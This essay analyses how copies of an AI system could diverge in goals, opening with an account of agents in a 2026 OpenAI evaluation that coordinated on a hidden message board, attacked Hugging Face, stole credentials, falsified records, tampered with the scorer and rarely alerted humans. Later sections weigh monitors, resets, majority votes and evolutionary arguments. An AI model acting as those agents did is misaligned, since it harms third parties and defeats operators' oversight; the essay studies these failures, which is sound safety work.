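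An attacking agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-looking description, and one analyst failed to make the deception clear in its summary. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first may have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission. The second analyst had never posted on the board, but it still treated the board's approval as a reason for leniency. Reading the transcript may have persuaded it, or its weights may have already inclined it that way.

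### The agents that held back

METR describes one agent that refused outright. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, judged the activity malicious and decided to stay away. METR doesn't say how many others refused. It searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were overstepping. In these, agents often acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope and went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

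Other agents took part in the attack but held back from some actions. One had credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to, on ethical grounds, but kept exploring with other stolen credentials. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. An agent called 38148C vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it complied. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first breakthrough had the same name, but with a lowercase c. If they were the same agent, the copy that helped start the attack also enforced one of its few limits.

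The reasoning behind the refusal also appears in the transcripts of agents that took part, but those agents decided differently. So the agents don't divide neatly into good copies and bad ones. Small differences in what an agent had read, or the random choice of a few words, could be enough to change a decision like this. A fault in the refusing agent's weights is also possible, but nothing in the reports suggests one.

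Agents that refused to join did not necessarily try to stop the attack. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, while others saw no way to reach anyone. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

Messages on the board could also wear down an agent's reluctance. Several projects needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's chance of passing. An agent called KAM1196A agreed to one and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had already seen its flag and so had nothing to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against it and then decided to go ahead. The agent that had invented a different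 experiment of this kind worked out the risk to its own score and quietly withdrew. Both agents weighed risks and benefits in a similar way, but only KAM1196A was under pressure from a peer.

### The board that came back

The July board followed an earlier one in the package store, where OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages since May and were sharing hacking methods by late June. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh one, which erased the messages. New test runs began on the evening of 7 July, and agents were using the new store to communicate within a day.

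This is good evidence that the earlier messages weren't the main cause. If the agents had picked up the habit only from text on the old board, deleting the text should have ended it. The deletion didn't change the agents' weights or their situation, which still included impossible tasks and a shared store.

OpenAI believes that training had strengthened the habit. It had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and some learned to improvise channels when the tool was off. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The models also tried more often to probe the surrounding computer systems, and some of these attempts earned rewards. These trends don't prove that training caused the July incident, and METR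 notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. But a tendency shared by all the copies would explain why over 90 per cent of those present joined in.

In the earlier formula for a copy's goal, such a tendency is part of *d*, the shift shared by every copy. The formula doesn't include circumstances, however, and two copies with the same goal may act differently if only one has an impossible task. From OpenAI's point of view, the whole population may have drifted, and the agent that refused was a welcome exception.

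Scaffolding could also have made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had locked the research model away after the attack, so the result may not apply to the agents that did most of the damage. If it does, copies with identical weights could split almost entirely according to the prompt each received.

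Information the agents stored also outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found security keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. The access passed between agents with different weights, without any weights being copied. OpenAI's security alert that day led it to stop the test, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the message board on 27 June, but the people on call had advised that the test could continue.

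### Did the attackers have a goal of their own?

Perhaps the agents took their assigned task too far. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that OpenAI's models may not have thought of their actions as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent in his company's systems "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. OpenAI's technical report likewise calls the attack a by-product of attempts to solve the test.

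METR's transcripts contradict the first part of this, since many agents wrote that they were acting outside the task, but support the idea that Hugging Face mattered to the agents only as a means. The main organiser of the cheating projects hoped that the company's systems were connected to the programs it had to break into. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, and it may just have run out of budget.

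The earlier test for a goal was to block the usual route and see whether the copy looks for another. These agents passed it easily, because when they couldn't solve their tasks, they tried to replace the target programs, falsify their records, interfere with the scorer and search another company's servers. They persistently pursued a passing score, whereas OpenAI wanted an honest measurement of their abilities. In that sense the agents' goals differed from OpenAI's, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

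Wanting to pass does not easily explain the volunteers, who risked their own scores to help other agents. Some had little to lose, since they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Others may have taken messages on the board as instructions. One wrote, "We should obey collective." But METR also found many agents that shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task and called this altruistic. They may have come to want every agent on the board to pass. That goal is easier to share than "I want to pass", because it gives all the copies the same thing to work for.

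The agents were all trying to beat the same scorer, but this shared aim did not prevent conflict. One agent found that its files had changed after it had told the others to leave them alone, and it suspected someone reckless or hostile. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and triggered an action that nobody wanted. After that, 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who was giving the orders.

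## How the sources of variation compare

Several sources of variation acted at once in the July attack, so we can't tell from the incident what each would have done alone. The table below applies the five tests to each of the eight sources separately. M marks a finding measured or observed in a real system, I marks an inference from a calculation or from how the system works, and U marks something unknown.

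| Source | Rate | Coherence | Inheritance | Sharing | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in stored weights | Close to zero with hashes and spare copies (I) | Usually unchanged, sometimes worse or broken (M); new goal (U) | Passes to every copy made from the file (I) | Every copy of that file (I) | A hash reveals it (I) |
| Faults in running models | Rare in protected memory (M) | Usually unchanged, sometimes worse or broken (M); new goal (U) | Ends at a reload, unless someone copies the running weights (I) | Almost always one copy (I) | Repeating the work on another machine reveals it (I) |
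| Faults in training | One noticed every week or two in large runs (M); missed faults (U) | Competence often survives (M); new goal (U) | Built into the finished model (I) | Every copy of the model (I) | The loss can look normal (M) |
| Fine-tuning | Routine (I); bad side effects with some models and data (M) | Competence survives, but the aim is often unsteady (M) | Saved in the new weights (I) | Every copy of the tuned file (I) | Standard tests can miss it (M) |
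| Scaffolding changes | Routine (I) | Fluent, with new behaviour (M); steady goal (U) | Survives a restart (I) | Every copy that loads the change (M) | A full hash reveals the edit but not its effect (I) |
| Self-modification | Constant in systems built for it (M) | Tests keep only agents that still work (M); new goal (U) | Descendants keep it (M) | Descendants and users of shared tools (I) | An agent can disable the check (M) |
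| Context | Different text all the time (I); changes of aim vary by model (M) | Competence survives (M); goal or role (U) | Ends with the run, unless a successor reads the history (M) | Copies that read similar text (I) | Logs reveal the text but not its effect (I) |
| Persistent memory | Possible at every edit (I); changes of aim (U) | Character can shift (M); new goal (U) | Survives a restart (M) | Every copy that retrieves the note (I) | Files reveal the text but not its effect (I) |

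### The entries that decide the matter

No row in the coherence column has an M for a steady rival goal. The hardware studies didn't test for one, the models trained on insecure code gave inconsistent answers, and the drifting traders may have been role-playing. The column does show that hardware faults that greatly change a model's behaviour tend to ruin its competence, while fine-tuning and new text mostly leave it intact.

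The sources differ more clearly in how many copies share a change. A faction requires a change that some copies share and others lack. Faults in training or in running models rarely produce one. Scaffolding changes often do, because different departments get different prompts, and a memory store may retrieve a note only for certain jobs.

A staged update also leaves some copies on the old version for a while. If an operator updates a tenth of the copies each day, the singleton runs two versions for nine days. Staging is a sensible precaution because the operator can spot trouble while only a tenth of the copies have it. But if the new version has a rival goal, staging also creates a faction of updated copies with that goal.

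The rows aren't independent, because a change can move from a short-lived place to a lasting one. Suppose a persuasive email leads one copy to favour a certain supplier. The copy records the preference in shared memory, where two hundred other copies read it. The operator later fine-tunes the model on logs of successful work, including theirs, which puts the preference in the weights. The new file has a valid hash. Restarting the first copy on the first day would have removed the preference, but a restart now reloads it with the weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that attacks can spread this way, because an agent's descendants directly inherit its experiences and the flaws in its tools.

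### Why random errors rarely produce a competent dissenter

A goal variant has to differ from the original in its goal and little else. A small random error usually changes neither the model's goal nor its competence, while a large one is likely to damage competence first, since almost everything a model does depends on it.

The odds are easier to see with text. Suppose a copy's instructions are 500 letters long and contain the word "north" once. Replacing two of its letters turns it into "south", but that is only one of about 78 million ways to replace two of the 500 letters. Nearly all the others produce typos, which a language model would usually ignore. A person could deliberately make this change in a few seconds.

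Fine-tuning and self-modification depend less on luck than weight corruption does, because gradient descent moves many weights together and the Darwin Gödel Machine discards broken agents. Those broken agents are also the variants an operator would spot most easily. Training can unintentionally produce fluent bad behaviour, as it did with GPT-4o.

However, random errors can sometimes produce a result that still makes sense. Changing one letter turns "access is now allowed" into "access is not allowed", which is dangerous because so much of the meaning depends on that letter. Few single errors should have such an effect in a network that spreads its goal over billions of weights, but many might in a network that follows a short explicit rule.

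### Enough copies and enough years

Even rare events become almost certain in a large enough population. Suppose, as assumed earlier, that unprotected memory has 240 bit flips per copy per day and that one flip in a billion creates a goal variant. A singleton with ten billion copies, all reloaded daily, would have about 2,400 goal variants by the end of each day.

That is about one copy in four million, and the proportion stays the same however many copies there are. The variants would also have different goals from one another. If each of the 16,000 suitable bits leads to a different goal, about 180 pairs of variants would share one, and the largest group with a single goal would usually have three members. They would have to find each other among ten billion copies before the next reload. If all the suitable flips led to the same goal, there would be 2,400 allies, which might be enough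 if some of them had important permissions. But nothing suggests that random flips lead to such similar goals, and error-correcting memory would repair nearly all of them anyway.

Long periods matter more when errors can accumulate. Suppose an operator makes each day's master file from a copy that ran the day before and never compares the two. A flip that creates a goal variant would get into the master about once in 11,000 years. But 240 ordinary flips would get in every day, and after 67 days one bit in a billion would be wrong. In the much smaller models that Wen and colleagues tested, all the faulty programming answers at error rates above that were broken text. The master file would probably stop working long before a goal variant appeared.

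The other sources of variation also accumulate over time. If a bad central update happens once in a thousand years, about a thousand will happen in a million years, and each one can reach every copy. A longer period therefore doesn't make hardware errors more frequent relative to common causes.

Random corruption could be a more important source of variation on analogue hardware. An analogue chip might store a weight as an electrical conductance, which can take any value within a range. Small deviations would then persist, whereas in digital memory they disappear at the next refresh. Most of them would be independent noise, but heat or ageing could shift the weights in the same direction on every chip of one design, so all the copies on those chips would share the change, much as quantised copies share their rounding errors. A hash couldn't certify the chips, because two readings of the same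 conductance are never exactly equal. The operator could keep a digital master and rewrite the chips from it, but would have to choose how much drift to tolerate between rewrites. It is unknown how months of such drift would affect a model's goals.

An adversary who chooses the error is a bigger problem than random corruption. At the assumed rate, one particular bit in one unprotected copy would flip by chance about once in 180 million years. An attacker who knows which bit to flip and can access the memory could flip it today. By searching, the attacker would find an error that leaves competence intact, and could then make the same change in every copy within reach. Weight corruption could divide a singleton in this way, but the goal would come from the attacker, who might find it easier to edit a system prompt than to search through trillions of bits.

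### Drift without any error

Much of the argument for a stable singleton rests on error correction, which ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. *AGI and Lock-in* points out in Section 6 that a correctly run program may still change a system's goals. An agent that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb, and nobody can be sure that this learning will never change its goals.

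Human goals change with hunger, ageing, social pressure and new arguments. The paper suggests that these tendencies were probably useful to our ancestors, and that developers who understood how training forms goals could remove or reduce them in an AI system. Today's language models don't get hungry, but they can respond to something like social pressure. Emails from investors helped lead the trading agents to drop their assigned goal.

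The comparison depends heavily on where a system keeps its goals. They might be separate from the rest of its thinking, for example in a formula that scores outcomes. The system could then learn about the world without changing the formula, and the operator could protect the formula with hashes and spare copies. Or the goals might be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, as they seem to be in people. Learning could change any of these, and no single file would hold the original goal. Current language models look more like people in this respect, although an agent such as Ada also keeps its stated values in a document.

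Storing the formula separately from the weights makes random errors more dangerous in one respect. Suppose the formula adds one point for each repaired machine, and a flipped sign bit makes it subtract a point instead. The agent would be as capable as before but would try to minimize repairs. This is the most plausible version of the copying-error theory. However, if the formula takes up a million bits and the weights take up 16 trillion, only about one random flip in 16 million would hit the formula. The operator could also easily store a thousand copies of such a small file.

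Even a perfectly preserved formula relies on concepts that the system has learned. If one copy comes to count software as a machine, the unchanged instruction to repair machines will lead it to do different work, while another copy might still take "machines" to mean lathes and pumps. *AGI and Lock-in* considers this problem especially hard because it is unclear what happens to a goal when its concepts change.

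The paper also compares copying errors directly with other sources of variation, in discussing whether something like a computer virus could evolve inside a stable institution. It expects error correction to reduce copying errors to practically nothing. The remaining variation would come from different AI systems working in different contexts and receiving different inputs, but the paper expects relatively little of it. The paper is right that contexts and inputs would cause more variation than copying errors. It is less certain that they would cause little variation, since experiments with recent models found large changes in behaviour from context alone, though those models hadn't had the extensive testing that the paper assumes.

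### What each remedy reaches

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several ways to keep an institution's goal steady even if some of its AI systems drift. They address different sources of variation, and most restrict learning.

| Remedy | Sources it reaches | What it misses | Cost in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to a tested state | Context, faults in running copies, recent self-modification | Anything already in the saved state, and memory stored elsewhere | Everything learned since the last reset |
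| Supervision by less-changed copies | Any source whose effects are visible in the work | Changes that the supervisor shares or doesn't recognise | Delays to work that the supervisor can't follow |
| Repeated testing | Any source, in the situations tested | Situations that testers can't produce | Delays before copies can use new skills |
| Majority vote | Faults in single copies and random drift | Shared causes | Loss of insights that only a minority has |
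| Avoiding troublesome inputs | Context and memory | Changes to weights or scaffolding | Possibly whole fields of knowledge |

Resets suit short jobs best. A copy that needs two days to learn a job and is reset every ten days spends a fifth of its time relearning it. Research may take years of accumulated knowledge, so the paper instead suggests supervision by copies that spend much less time on the topic and must approve every new insight or design. These supervisors couldn't judge everything the researcher did, but they might prevent a catastrophe.

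For difficult or high-stakes decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, tell them only what they need to know, and give each copy the evidence and arguments in a different order. If their verdicts depended on the order, that would suggest that context was determining the decision.

Supervisors also need to know which goal to enforce. They could each rely on their own understanding of it, or check whether the other copies intend to follow a central interpretation. The paper leans towards a central interpretation for complex goals, because separate parts of an institution might otherwise acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. But a mistake in the central interpretation reaches every copy, so preventing factions this way increases the risk that all the copies drift together. To reduce that risk, the paper proposes having several interpreters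 settle their disagreements before anyone else acts.

Testing can detect variation from almost any source, but testers can't reproduce every situation. For example, a copy could behave well until someone showed it the two enormous prime factors of a well-known number that nobody has managed to factor. The copy could check them instantly by multiplying them, but the testers couldn't produce them for a rehearsal, because factoring such a number may be practically impossible. The paper proposes supervising a copy closely whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and inspecting its internal calculations if tools for that become good enough. Testers could also drift after reading whatever changed the copy under test, but a few unaffected ones could raise the alarm and have everyone reset.

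If all this fails, a cautious institution could stop its copies from thinking about certain subjects. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. That would protect its goal from new arguments, but it might leave the institution unable to escape the Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Given these options, *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution could more likely than not eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. This is plausible for drift that begins in running copies, but resets and supervision are less convincing remedies for a bad fine-tune or prompt that has already become part of the trusted state. The paper also notes that frequent resets and some of the tests might be seriously wrong if AI systems have morally important interests.

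### Three votes and one cause

A majority vote is good at removing independent errors. If each of three copies is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001 per cent.

If a single cause makes all three copies wrong together 1 per cent of the time, the majority is also wrong 1 per cent of the time, more than thirty times as often as if each copy erred independently at that rate. Adding more copies that share the cause doesn't help. A unanimous vote would also mislead an operator who assumed the copies were independent, because three independent copies would all be wrong only once in a million votes.

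Most real cases are in between. Suppose each copy is still wrong about 1 per cent of the time, but a tenth of its errors come from a cause that affects all three at once. The majority is then wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, independent errors would almost never produce a wrong majority, but the common cause would still make the majority wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time.

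*AGI and Lock-in* describes a vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. The vote helps if the backgrounds cause the errors, but not if the errors are in the weights the voters share. Hendrycks notes that a group of varied AI systems tends to make better decisions than a single one, so a singleton could train its voters separately. But separately trained models might also end up with different goals, so the singleton would give up some of its unity to get more independent votes.

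### Do AI systems mutate?

The source of variation is also part of a wider dispute over whether AI systems will evolve. Hendrycks expects variation mainly because many organisations will adapt AI systems to their own needs. One company might tell its agents not to break the law, and another might tell them not to get caught. A model trained from scratch would still resemble its predecessors if it used the same data and architecture. Later, AI systems might change their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. His argument, which doesn't depend on hardware errors, is that competition would favour agents with weaker restraints and eventually produce selfish ones.

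In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) object that Hendrycks doesn't say clearly whether AI mutations will be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers. They mention the accuracy of DNA copying for comparison. The copying machinery makes about one error per 100,000 letters, but proofreading and repair reduce the mutation rate in complex cells to generally at most one per ten billion. Copying a 2-terabyte weight file with that accuracy would leave up to 1,600 wrong bits in each copy, whereas a hash check is designed to catch even one.

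Boudry and Friederich expect designers to make large, planned changes to AI systems and to borrow features from unrelated ones. But they think it matters more who does the selecting. Even if variation is random, a breeder can select for obedience, as people have done with many dogs. On this view, AI systems are domesticated as long as humans decide which ones get copied. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since a breeder can also select for aggression. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision.

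*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*PNAS*, April 2026), similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They see more danger in the source of variation itself. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might likewise work out what it needs to survive and then find code that provides it.

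Lo and Zhao's model gives the speed claim some support, because learning and search usually beat selection in it by a wide margin. Müller and colleagues also doubt that domestication is a good comparison. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which did not affect who was in control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help the systems deceive people and escape. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction would then favour the systems best at evading it.

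Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human without making them harder to control. Müller and colleagues also object that many users and competitors now modify AI systems, with no central breeder. Boudry replies that plants and animals had many independent breeders too, and that differing preferences among breeders make it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish.

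*PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's case and, in July, *Reply to Boudry* (2026) by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal a rare catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They accept that this copying isn't yet a result of evolution, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

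Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He argues that language models don't deceive in the biological sense, because a deceiver has to gain something for itself. In his view, the models have narrow targets that depend on the situation and no drives of their own.

His comparison with dogs doesn't fully answer the worry about rare failures. Dog breeders never faced an animal that was gentle in every test and vicious only when someone mentioned a particular topic. Selection could also favor such failures in a system with no goals. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that variants that behave safely in tests and unsafely in use would do better than variants that are always safe, because safety puts a variant at some disadvantage. It argues that they would also do better than openly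 unsafe variants, which the tests remove. This is a good argument, but the paper overstates its evidence when it treats Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment as confirmation. That experiment studied what a model learned in training and did not test selection among many generations of agents.

A singleton could split even if Boudry is right about evolution. A singleton that decides which copies to run is a breeder in his sense, so the uncontrolled selection he worries about might never begin. But copies can form a faction without a drive for dominance. Hundreds of agents in the July attack worked together, against OpenAI's wishes, to pass a test, a narrow goal that depended on their situation.

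*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter about the *PNAS* article, lists the ways an agent might vary: rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, tool creation and self-modification. The list doesn't include hardware errors. Rana and Singh would require developers to record the origins of every prompt, memory state, tool library, adapter and merged model. If one copy turned out to favour the northern workshop, the operator could then look up which prompt, adapter and notes it had been using, and find every other copy with the same ones.
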